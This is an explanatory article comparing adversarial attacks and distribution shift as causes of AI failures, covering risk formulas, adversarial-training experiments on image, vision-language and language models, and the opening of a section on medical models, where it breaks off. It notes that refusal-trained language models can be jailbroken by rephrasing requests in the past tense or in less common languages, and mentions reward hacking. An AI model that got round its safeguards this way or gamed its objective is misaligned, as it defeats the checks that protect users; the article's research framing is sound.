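# Adversarial Attacks and Distribution Shift as Causes of Real-World AI Failures

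## What counts as an adversarial example and what counts as distribution shift

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately chosen or altered to make a model err. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use, and it arises without anyone trying to cause errors. A stop sign becomes an adversarial example when someone adds a sticker designed to make a car's camera misread the sign. If the camera's software misreads the sign because it is covered in snow and the software learned from photographs of dry streets, the cause is distribution shift.

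Research on robustness (how well a model's accuracy holds up when its inputs change) has concentrated on adversarial attacks and distribution shift. Anyone who funds, builds or regulates AI systems has to decide how much attention each deserves, and to do that they need definitions that can sort actual failures. The published definitions overlap, partly out of carelessness and partly because the two problems are mathematically related.

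### Training, test and deployment data

A machine-learning model is a statistical relationship between inputs and outputs that a computer fits to examples, in a process called training. Developers usually hold back some of the examples, called test data, and measure the model on them after training. Deployment data are the data the system receives once people start using it.

A good test score predicts good performance in deployment only if the test inputs resemble the deployment inputs. The standard assumption is that both are drawn independently from one distribution, meaning a set of possible cases and how often each occurs. Some departures from this assumption are harmless. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a neural network trained on black-and-white pictures of cats and dogs. It will probably cope with similar pictures in colour, but it cannot give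 the right answer for a picture of a fish. People are also poor at predicting which inputs will be meaningfully different for a model.

In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, the philosopher Jonathan Vandenburgh (2023) describes a less obvious case, based on earlier experiments. He imagines a hospital that trains a model to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays, using negative images from a US National Institutes of Health collection and positive images from a collection on GitHub. The model does very well on the test, partly because it uses differences between the collections that have nothing to do with disease, such as the amount of empty space above the patient's shoulders. If the test images come from the same two collections, this shortcut works on them too, and the problem appears only when the hospital uses the model on X-rays from somewhere else.

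### Adversarial risk

Researchers do not agree on what makes an input adversarial. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts the broad definition given above and emphasizes "that an adversary supplied it, not that the example itself is somehow special". Much of the literature uses a narrower definition, which requires a small, often invisible change to an image that the model had classified correctly. This definition goes back to a surprising early finding about image classifiers. The broad definition is better for studying what harms people, because an attacker who can get past a system with a crude trick has no reason to be subtle.

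The usual measure is adversarial risk. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input, $y$ for the correct answer and $\ell$ for the loss, a number that says how bad an error is. In the simplest version the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is just the error rate. Then

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\,\sup_{x'\in S(x)}\ell\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

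The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over cases from the ordinary distribution $P$, and "sup" means the largest value obtainable. The formula therefore gives the average loss when an attacker replaces each ordinary input with whichever permitted alternative does the most damage. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) states the formula with $S(x)$ as the set of all inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. If a classifier gets 5 of 100 unaltered images wrong, and some permitted alteration causes an error on another 40, its ordinary risk is 0.05 and its adversarial risk is 0.45.

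Whether an input counts as an adversarial example depends on $S(x)$, the set of allowed changes. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) equates that set with the threat model. Security specialists generally use the term more broadly, for all the assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by how much freedom they have. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop or re-film the picture as long as viewers can still enjoy the fight. A malware author can write any program that still does its job. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with a false face has almost no constraints. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attacker would need the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original, but found no compelling example, although dozens of defence papers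 had assumed roughly that situation.

Adversarial risk averages the worst-case loss around each input, so a model can have low adversarial risk and still perform terribly on particular inputs. For this reason, *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) distinguishes it from worst-case risk, the highest loss anywhere in the input space, for which adversarial risk is only a lower bound. In practice, nobody computes the "sup" exactly for a large network. Researchers run an attack algorithm and report what it finds, so a weak algorithm can make a model look more robust than it is. According to Gilmer and colleagues, three re-evaluations had shown by 2018 that 18 proposed defences were weaker than first reported. A positive adversarial risk also does not necessarily mean that the model is flawed. Pydi and Jog note that even the best possible classifier has some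 adversarial risk if the two classes are less than $2\epsilon$ apart, since an attacker can then push an item of one class to where items of the other are.

### Shift loss

Distribution shift is defined without reference to an attacker. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and labels in the training domain and that in the test domain. Its example is a classifier that learns to recognise chairs and bicycles from photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings.

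The definition concerns the data alone. How much the model suffers is a separate quantity, the shift loss. With $P$ for the training distribution and $Q$ for the deployment distribution, it is

$$\Delta(f)=\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

or in words, the average loss where people use the model minus the average loss on data like those it learned from. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, work through a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. Trained on West Virginia, it is right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. The error rate goes from 0.30 to 0.39, so the shift loss is 0.09.

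The model makes 39 errors in every 100 Maryland predictions and 30 in every 100 in its home setting, so the shift loss is only the additional 9. Shift loss can also be zero, or negative if the new data are easier, so a monitoring system that detects a change in the inputs has not necessarily detected a failure.

### The formula that connects them

A third quantity, distributionally robust risk, contains both of the others:

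$$R_{\text{dro}}(f)=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{Q}$ is a family of distributions that the deployment data might follow, and the risk is the average loss under the worst member of the family. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must decide how much stock to order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. A cautious seller orders the quantity with the best worst-case result across all demand patterns with that mean and variance.

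If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the deployment distribution, the robust risk is the deployment loss, and subtracting the training loss gives the shift loss. For adversarial risk, $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution reachable from $P$ by moving each input at most $\epsilon$ without changing its label. Pydi and Jog prove that, under a mild technical condition on the loss, the robust risk over this family equals the adversarial risk, so an attacker who alters inputs one at a time can do exactly as much damage as one who picks a whole new distribution under the same limit on movement.

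Mathematically, an attack is a kind of distribution shift, and some authors classify it that way. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists "adversarial distribution shift" next to shifts between subgroups and shifts to unseen data. The usage is coherent, but it obscures the fact that the distributions in Pydi and Jog's theorem keep the frequency of each label fixed and move every input only a short way. A winter in which fifty times as many patients have pneumonia breaks the first condition, and a move from photographs to paintings breaks the second unless $\epsilon$ is enormous. Whether training against attacks helps with shifts like these therefore has to be tested by experiment.

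It also hides the fact that attackers respond to defenses. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any fixed method of producing adversarial examples defines some distribution of inputs, and that a defender who sees samples from it can train on them. Once the attacker's method depends on the defender's current model, the defender has no stable distribution to learn. A natural shift such as fog does not change in response to a carmaker's improved fog detection. This difference is the best practical reason for distinguishing attacks from distribution shift.

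### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

The joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ factorises in two ways, $P(X,Y)=P(Y\mid X)\,P(X)=P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)$. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies distribution shifts in the standard way, by which factor changes and which stays the same.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label, $P(Y\mid X)$, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Brightness and contrast differ, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

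In label shift, the frequency of the labels changes but the distribution of inputs for each label, $P(X\mid Y)$, stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the detector flags 5%. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months, but it is more common in January, and a model trained on the August data will tend to underestimate it when the image is ambiguous. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* explains that if the true rate is known, Bayes' rule can correct the predictions without retraining. A rise from 0.1% to 5% multiplies the prior odds of pneumonia by about 53, so a patient to whom the August model gave a 2% chance of pneumonia actually has a chance of about 52%. If the new rate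 is unknown, Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate it from unlabelled images and a record of how often the model confuses each class with every other.

Concept drift is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, so the same input now calls for a different answer. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) gives the example of patchy "ground-glass" opacities in a chest X-ray. Doctors might have labelled some patterns of these opacities as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as Covid-19 pneumonia afterwards. This is perhaps the hardest of the shifts to adapt to, because $P(Y\mid X)$ is what the model was trained to learn. Training on the old data now teaches the model wrong answers, so somebody has to collect and label new data.

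Researchers use these terms inconsistently. *CaDrift* (2026) reserves "distributional shift" for real concept drift and calls covariate shift "virtual" concept drift. A textbook treatment, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), describes label shift as a change in the labels while the inputs keep their distribution. Under the stricter definitions, such a change would have to involve concept drift. In the medical literature, Covid-19 has been classed as covariate, label and concept shift. Dombrowski and colleagues count a new disease in the patient population as the first, the higher chance of illness given the same symptoms as the second, and the relabelled opacities as the third.

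Real cases also usually combine several kinds of shift. When a model for predicting employment was moved from West Virginia to Maryland, Cai and colleagues split the lost accuracy into three parts: more people of a kind the model already found difficult, people with the same recorded characteristics but different odds of being employed, and people of a kind rare or absent in the training data. Reweighting the old data may deal with the first part. The second requires new labels from Maryland or better predictors, and the third requires a survey aimed at the unfamiliar groups. An engineer therefore needs a more specific diagnosis than "distribution shift" to choose a remedy.

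### A rule for sorting failures

Two tests, applied in order, are enough to classify most failures. A failure is adversarial if somebody chose the input to make the system err. If nobody did, and the data differ from the training data in a way that explains the error, the failure was caused by distribution shift.

The order matters because most attacks also produce unusual data, so if the data question came first, nearly every attack would count as shift. The closest precedent is *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy by Microsoft and Harvard researchers that divides failures into intentional and unintentional ones. It lists distributional shifts and common corruptions, such as noise or tilting, as unintentional. Its intentional category is wider than the first question, since it includes stealing a model and extracting private training data,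 neither of which requires the system to make an error. It also includes poisoning, in which an attacker contaminates the training data. Poisoning is an adversarial attack, but it involves no adversarial example in the sense used here. For aviation and other certified industries, *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) singles out the same two operational faults, conditions inconsistent with training and adversarial inputs.

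Many failures involve neither adversarial examples nor distribution shift. The clearest example is the employment model's 30% error rate in its home state, which reflects ordinary errors on familiar data. Some errors of this kind are called "natural adversarial examples", a misleading name because there is no adversary. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists coding errors, ambiguous requirements and inadequate testing, which can make any software fail. It also lists reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. The fault there lies in the objective, and more varied data would not necessarily fix it. Misuse also falls outside both categories. When a fraudster clones a voice to deceive a victim's family, the voice generator does exactly what the user asks.

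Five cases test the rule:

| Case | Did somebody choose the input to cause an error? | Do the data differ from training data? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faded stop sign | No | Yes, if faded signs were rare in training | Distribution shift |
| A stop sign with designed stickers | Yes | No need to ask | Adversarial example |
| A spammer's new spelling | Yes | No need to ask | Adversarial example (evasion) |
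| A new hospital's patients | No | Yes | Distribution shift |
| A jailbreak | Yes, to defeat a safeguard | No need to ask | Adversarial attack; the harm is misuse |

Intent can determine whether a stop sign failure counts as adversarial or as distribution shift. Gilmer and colleagues observe that somebody who wants cars to run a junction can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Wind knocks signs down too. The camera records the same empty post in both cases, but the deliberate act is adversarial and the wind causes distribution shift. A teenager who covers a sign in band stickers, with no thought of self-driving cars, has also caused distribution shift. If the training set held thousands of faded signs, however, an error on one more is an ordinary error. Classifying these failures requires a record of what happened and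 why, because the image alone can't settle the question, and failure reports often lack such a record.

The rule departs most from common usage in the case of spam. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) calls filtering an "arms race" and also describes it as a problem of concept drift. The second description fits in that the mail changes and the old model becomes less accurate. But under the rule, a change is adversarial when a spammer makes it to evade the filter, for example by respelling a drug's name. When spam changes because a different product or scam has become popular, the resulting loss of accuracy counts as distribution shift. Both kinds of change occur together in a real mail stream, and a measured fall in accuracy doesn't distinguish them.

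The new hospital is easy to classify as distribution shift, but the kind of shift is hard to identify because its patients, scanners and disease rates may all differ from the old one's. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* argues for dropping the requirement that $P(Y\mid X)$ stay fixed under covariate shift, because some unmeasured factor often changes both the patients and their outcomes. The argument is sound for hospitals, but dropping the requirement makes the term "covariate shift" less precise. Either definition gives the same answer about whether a failure counts as an adversarial example or distribution shift.

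A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a language model to do what its safeguards forbid. Somebody chose the words to make a safeguard fail, so the answer to the first question is yes. The harm comes later, from what the user does with the model's answer, which is misuse. If the user got the same answer by plainly asking a model without safeguards, the harm could be the same, but there would have been no attack. A count of causes and a count of harms will therefore treat jailbreaks differently, and both can be correct.

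### Four meanings of "more important"

People often mean different things when they argue about whether adversarial examples or distribution shift matters more. The simplest meaning is that one causes more failures than the other. But failure counts depend on what people record, and distribution shift is easy to miss because it seldom looks like an event. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a blood-glucose monitor trained on obese younger men and used by older men who are not obese. Its performance could deteriorate gradually, and MAUDE, a US database of adverse events with medical devices, has no way to report the cause, because a change in the patient population is not an "adverse event".

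Total harm is the product of exposure (how much people use the system), the failure rate and the severity of each failure, so the more frequent kind of failure can do less harm. Suppose a hospital network's software reads a million scans a year, and a new scanner adds one wrong reading per hundred, each requiring a $100 repeat scan. This distribution shift causes 10,000 failures and costs $1 million. If criminals get past a bank's face-recognition login just 50 times that year and take $40,000 each time, they steal $2 million, which is twice the harm.

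Shift loss fits into this product directly because it is already a difference in failure rates under actual conditions. Adversarial risk does not, because it is calculated as if every input were attacked. A classifier whose accuracy drops from 95% to zero under attack may do no extra harm all year if nobody attacks it. Converting the laboratory figure into harm requires knowing how often attacks occur and what attackers gain, and the formula includes neither.

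A third meaning is the worst possible harm. Adversarial attacks seem more dangerous by this measure, since attackers can pick the most damaging target and moment and then repeat whatever worked. But distribution shift can also cause widespread harm. A pandemic can change the inputs to every hospital model in a country within weeks, and a thousand copies of one model will tend to fail in the same way. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophe may reasonably rank the two problems differently from someone who adds up ordinary losses.

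For a funder, the relevant measure is how much harm further research could prevent, and ranking by it can reverse any of the other rankings. Label shift may do great damage in clinics every winter, but where the new disease rate is known, correcting for it takes one line of arithmetic. Clinics lack someone to apply the correction, so a hospital employee who checks the calibration each month might prevent a lot of harm, while another paper would prevent little. The 18 weakened defences raise a similar doubt about attacks, which might do great harm that another paper would not reduce.

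## Laboratory tests of whether the two failures share a cause and a cure

If training a model to withstand attacks also prepared it for fog, new cameras and unfamiliar patients, it would hardly matter which of the two problems a funder funded. Researchers usually test this with adversarial training. At each step, an attack algorithm alters the training examples to raise the model's loss as far as the permitted change allows, and the model learns from the altered examples with their correct labels. So far, this has helped with random noise and blur but has done little for most natural shifts in older image classifiers. It has done considerable damage in newer models when the training data were narrow.

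### Random noise and the nearest error

The best argument for a common cause is geometric. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked whether it is surprising that a classifier can handle random noise fairly well and still fail on an altered image that looks identical to the original. They began with a linear classifier, whose decision boundary (the surface where its answer changes) is flat. Suppose the boundary lies at distance $d$ from a correctly classified image, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. The noise pushes the image in every direction at once, but only the push straight toward the boundary can change the answer, and the size of that push is itself Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The error rate is therefore

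$$\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $n=150{,}528$ pixel values. Suppose noise with $\sigma=0.1$ causes an error 1% of the time. A standard normal variable falls below −2.33 with probability 1%, so the nearest error is $2.33\sigma$, or about 0.23, away. The typical length of the noise is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, or about 39. An attacker can thus succeed with a change some 170 times smaller than noise that is harmless 99 times in 100. This can happen even if the classifier has no unusual flaw, because random noise lies almost entirely in directions that make no difference, while the attacker's change lies entirely in the one direction that does. The ratio grows with the size of the image. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs with 3,072 pixel values each, it is only about 24.

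Neural networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula fits them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger benchmark with photographs in 1,000 categories. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network erred 1% of the time, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to what the formula predicts for a flat boundary. For one picture of a panda, noise produced the answer "miniature poodle" once in a thousand tries. The formula predicted an error at distance 0.25, and a targeted attack found one at 0.19. An attack that counted any wrong answer as a success found one at 0.024, so the formula estimates the distance only roughly.

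For images that are already noisy, a theorem makes the link exact for error regions of any shape, not just those with a flat boundary. If a model errs on a fraction $\mu < 1/2$ of the noisy copies of an image, at least half of those copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. With the numbers above, that distance is again 0.23. A developer can move errors further than this from noisy images only by reducing the error rate in noise. The theorem covers only Gaussian noise, so what happens with fog or a new scanner remains open.

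Ford and colleagues then trained models and tested them on 15 types of simulated corruption, each at five severities. Adversarial training and training on noisy images both raised the average score, with adversarial training helping more on blur and noisy images helping more on noise. But both methods sharply reduced accuracy on fog and low contrast. At the most severe level of contrast corruption, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model was 85.7% accurate, compared with 55.3% for an adversarially trained one. One plausible reason is that low contrast shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels, and adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to small differences.

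Robustness to noise was also very specific. An ImageNet model trained on noisy images classified 57% of heavily noisy pictures correctly when the program added the noise in memory. It classified only 10% correctly on the published version of the same test, which stores the noisy pictures as compressed JPEG files. People can barely see the compression artefacts, and nobody designed them to fool the model.

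*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a more hopeful review, argues that adversarial robustness can improve robustness to a wide range of shifts "when tuned properly", and notes that the improvement is provable for random noise. It also acknowledges that the distance measures used to build attacks often don't match how natural data vary. Fog, for instance, changes pixel values by far more than adversarial training allows.

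### New photographs and effective robustness

Simulated fog alters existing photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) instead tested models on new photographs, as similar to the old ones as they could make them. They rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet from the original sources. For ImageNet, they searched Flickr for pictures uploaded in a similar period, hired Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to check the labels under the original instructions, and sampled 10,000 images. Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%.

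The drop is too large to be chance, because the sampling error with 10,000 images is about one point. Overfitting to the old test set, which researchers had reused for years, is also an unlikely explanation. The newest models had been tuned the most against that set and should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that their images were a little harder because of small differences in how the workers had selected them. When they kept only the easiest candidates, the models almost exactly matched their old accuracies. The researchers had done their best to avoid a distribution shift, but this one still lowered accuracy by as much as the field had gained in about five years.

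The losses were also very regular. On ImageNet, accuracy on the new photographs was about 1.11 times accuracy on the old ones, minus 20.2 points, so a model that scored 75% on the old test could expect about 63% on the new one. This makes robustness treatments hard to evaluate, because anything that improves a model in general will also improve its score on shifted data. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, dealt with the problem by measuring effective robustness:

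$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted test, and $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy that an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy would reach. They estimated $\beta$ by rescaling the accuracies of 78 models trained without robustness treatment and fitting a line to them. If $\beta$ is the line from the re-collection study, a treated model that scores 75% on the old test and 66% on the new one has an effective robustness of about 3 points.

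A treatment can raise this number and still be useless if it lowers accuracy on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculated relative robustness, which is the treated model's accuracy on the shifted test minus the accuracy of the same model without the treatment. A useful treatment has to score above zero on both measures.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including simulated corruptions, attacks and seven natural shifts. Some robustness treatment had been applied to 86 of the models. Many of the treatments worked against the synthetic changes they were designed for but gave little or no consistent gain on natural shifts. Across the models with a treatment or extra data, effective robustness on the re-collected ImageNet photographs had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness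 to simulated corruptions, and −0.05 with robustness to attacks.

There were exceptions. On neighbouring video frames, which look nearly identical to people, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test set and 4.9 on another. But their relative robustness was negative, at −8.5 and −0.7 points for one common architecture. They did better than their poor ordinary accuracy would predict, but models without adversarial training still got more frames right. Adversarial training can help with a natural shift, as it did on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, where one adversarially trained model had 22.7 points of effective robustness and 5.7 of relative robustness.

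More training data was the only treatment that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On the re-collected photographs, the best result came from a model trained on 300 million extra images, which lost 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. Another model trained on the same images did no better than expected. Shrinking the ImageNet training set by up to a factor of 32 lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness. The variety or quality of the data may therefore matter more than the amount.

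A later benchmark of 55 ImageNet models, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), describes an inherent trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within any one architecture. In this benchmark too, pre-training on more data improved natural robustness.

### Adversarial training of vision-language models

The classifiers in those studies mostly learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs, whereas vision-language models learn from hundreds of millions of captioned images. OpenAI's CLIP, the most studied of these models, learned to match 400 million web images with their captions. It classifies a new image by choosing the phrase that fits it best, such as "a photo of a dog". In the experiments for *R-TPT* (2025), a version of CLIP coped with natural variants of ImageNet but classified only 0.1% of ImageNet images correctly under attack.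 CLIP's varied training data had thus made it robust to some natural shifts but not to attacks.

*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative test of the reverse direction, whether protection against attacks carries over to natural shifts. It compares ordinary CLIP with two versions that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained a little further) on attacked ImageNet images. TeCoA uses ImageNet's labels, while FARE needs no labels and works on the model's internal representation of each image. Wang and colleagues also included their own model, ΔCLIP, which they trained adversarially from the start on about a billion web images. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255.

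| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet under attack | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Average of five natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 75.5% | 0% | 68.9% | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 39.6% | 19.8% | 50.4% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 43.9% | 23.7% | 53.3% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 46.1% | 67.1% |

ObjectNet shows everyday objects in unusual settings, and ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong. The average also covers the re-collected ImageNet photographs, ImageNet-R and a set of sketches. (The figure for ordinary CLIP under attack comes from a version that takes larger images.)

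On the standard ImageNet test, TeCoA lost less than one point of accuracy and went from no protection against attack to 42.5% accuracy under attack. But its accuracy fell by 29 points on ObjectNet and by 51 on ImageNet-A. A developer who checked only ordinary ImageNet accuracy and resistance to attack would have missed these drops.

Some of the 21 points that TeCoA lost on average may come from fine-tuning on ImageNet rather than from the attacks, since fine-tuning might make CLIP forget some of what it learned from the web. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet reduces CLIP's effective robustness on these five shifts, though a significant amount remains.

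ΔCLIP shows that adversarial training doesn't have to be this destructive. It did about as well on ImageNet-A as OpenCLIP, an openly available model with no adversarial training, which scored 46.5%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned models had overfitted to ImageNet, whose images are much less diverse than CLIP's original data. But ΔCLIP is also larger than those models and had different training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*. They fine-tuned CLIP on attacked versions of a million captioned web images, about as many as ImageNet has, and trained it to match images with captions, as in its original training. Across 14 datasets, this model resisted attacks better and kept more of CLIP's general abilities than models fine-tuned on ImageNet in the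 usual way.

Newer comparisons give similar results. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 vision-language models and found that adversarially fine-tuned CLIP usually did worse than ordinary CLIP on what they call natural adversarial examples. Two of their three kinds of image are attacks in the usual sense: objects with misleading words attached, and pictures generated from prompts that an algorithm had optimised to cause errors. The third, ImageNet-A, is relevant to natural shift, and the fine-tuned models averaged 34% on it. SigLIP2, a newer model from a different family, did best overall, perhaps because its training data was more varied. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares four CLIP models with the same architecture but different training data. Their failure rates on moderately corrupted images ranged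 from 13% to 26%, and careful selection of the data mattered more than volume.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy even on images that are neither attacked nor shifted. FARE reduced it from 75.5% to 70.8% on ordinary ImageNet. TeCoA's ImageNet score doesn't show this loss because TeCoA trains on ImageNet's own labels, which raises the score. But on a dataset of car models, its accuracy was 37.8%, against 77.9% for ordinary CLIP. The loss also carries over to systems built on CLIP. When Wang and colleagues replaced the ordinary image encoder in a question-answering model with TeCoA's, the model's score on questions about text in pictures dropped from 37.0 to 19.5. They add that adversarial training often needs an extra five to ten times as much computing.

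An alternative is to leave the model's weights unchanged and adjust the text prompt while the system is running, as *R-TPT* does. This raised accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 0.1% to 47.7%, with accuracy on unattacked images close to that of a similar method without the defence. It also worked on shifted versions of ImageNet, so it is probably the nearest thing in these studies to a single remedy for both problems. However, the gain came from the adjustment at run time, so the result doesn't show that a model that has learned to resist attacks will also handle new data.

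### Adversarial training of language models

There is less evidence on language models, partly because a natural shift is harder to define for a model trained on much of the internet. Developers use adversarial training mainly to stop models from giving harmful answers. They generate attacks meant to elicit such answers and train the model to refuse.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that an adversarially trained model may refuse a request that contains a computer-optimised attack, then comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it into a less common language. People use these rewordings as jailbreaks, but a user who writes in another language could also get past the safeguard without meaning to. Hu and colleagues distinguish errors on slightly altered training prompts from errors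 on ordinary prompts that resemble none of the training prompts. Adversarial training searches thoroughly for the worst small change to each training prompt but neglects the second kind of error.

Their remedy was more varied training data. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they used a second language model to generate 1,000 prompts that might lead to the harmful answer, kept the 16 most effective, and ran adversarial training on those. The resulting models resisted a range of attacks considerably better than models trained on a fixed set of prompts, so more varied examples helped, as they had with CLIP. But they measured only resistance to attack, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the models also became more reliable on harmless but unfamiliar requests.

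*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) applies distributionally robust risk, the formula that contains both adversarial risk and deployment loss, to the same problem. Its method gives more weight to the adversarial examples that are hardest for the model. Attacks succeeded much less often, and usefulness fell about as much as with earlier methods. The method only reweights the prompts in its training set, so a language or topic missing from that set gets no weight, even though the mathematics seems as if it should cover natural shift too.

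In *Loyal Agents* (2026), adversarial training did not lower a model's scores on unrelated tasks. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against adversaries so that it would protect the interests of the party it represents. Its score rose from 88.9% to 92.6% on school mathematics problems, from 57.8% to 60.4% on harder ones, and from 61.6% to 63.9% on a test of story endings. It also solved one more problem than before on a set of 30 competition problems. This is one model and one training run, so the small gains may be due to chance, but there is no sign of the collapse seen in fine-tuned CLIP.

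The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) is more optimistic and presents adversarial training as a way to improve performance on shifted data. It cites FreeLB, a method that adds small perturbations to a language model's inputs during training and improves generalisation in most cases. The proposed explanation is that the model learns smoother decision boundaries. This is plausible for new inputs close to the training examples, but less convincing for translations and changes of tense, which adversarially trained models still get wrong.

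A small study of prompting methods found no stable relation between the two kinds of robustness. Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested one method meant for attacks and another meant for shifted data on both problems. On a test with attacked prompts, the method meant for attacks raised the accuracy of the model Mixtral from 80% to 86% but lowered that of Llama-2-13b from 77% to 58%. The method meant for shift raised Llama-2-13b to 81% and lowered Mixtral to 69%. Across all the tests, the correlation between the two kinds of robustness was positive for Mixtral, negative for Llama-2-13b and neutral for the smaller Llama-2-7b. The signs of these correlations are weak evidence, because the two shifted datasets had only 300 and 100 examples and the researchers assumed, without checking, that the models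 had not seen similar data. All the models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

### How often the failures occur in use

None of these experiments can show how often attacks or shifts occur in deployed systems, because the researchers set the frequency themselves. Wang and colleagues, for instance, attacked every image in their sample, using detailed knowledge of the model that real attackers may lack. The actual frequency has to come from records of deployed systems.

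The natural test sets are just as artificial in this respect. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong, so TeCoA's 51-point loss there doesn't mean that it would misclassify half of a user's holiday pictures. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets cover only a few of the possible shifts. They also warn against using their results as a reason to stop work on adversarial examples, which they call "a genuine security problem" whether or not robustness to them transfers.

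## Failures of deployed medical models and automated vehicles

Hospitals and road-safety agencies keep better records of AI failures than most users of AI do. A hospital usually finds out within days whether a patient had the disease that a model predicted, and a serious crash leaves sensor logs that investigators can review second by second. Distribution shift appears repeatedly in these records, but usually alongside poor design or an inattentive operator. Confirmed attacks are very rare, though the records would miss some attacks.

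### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can shut down a patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. The model alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

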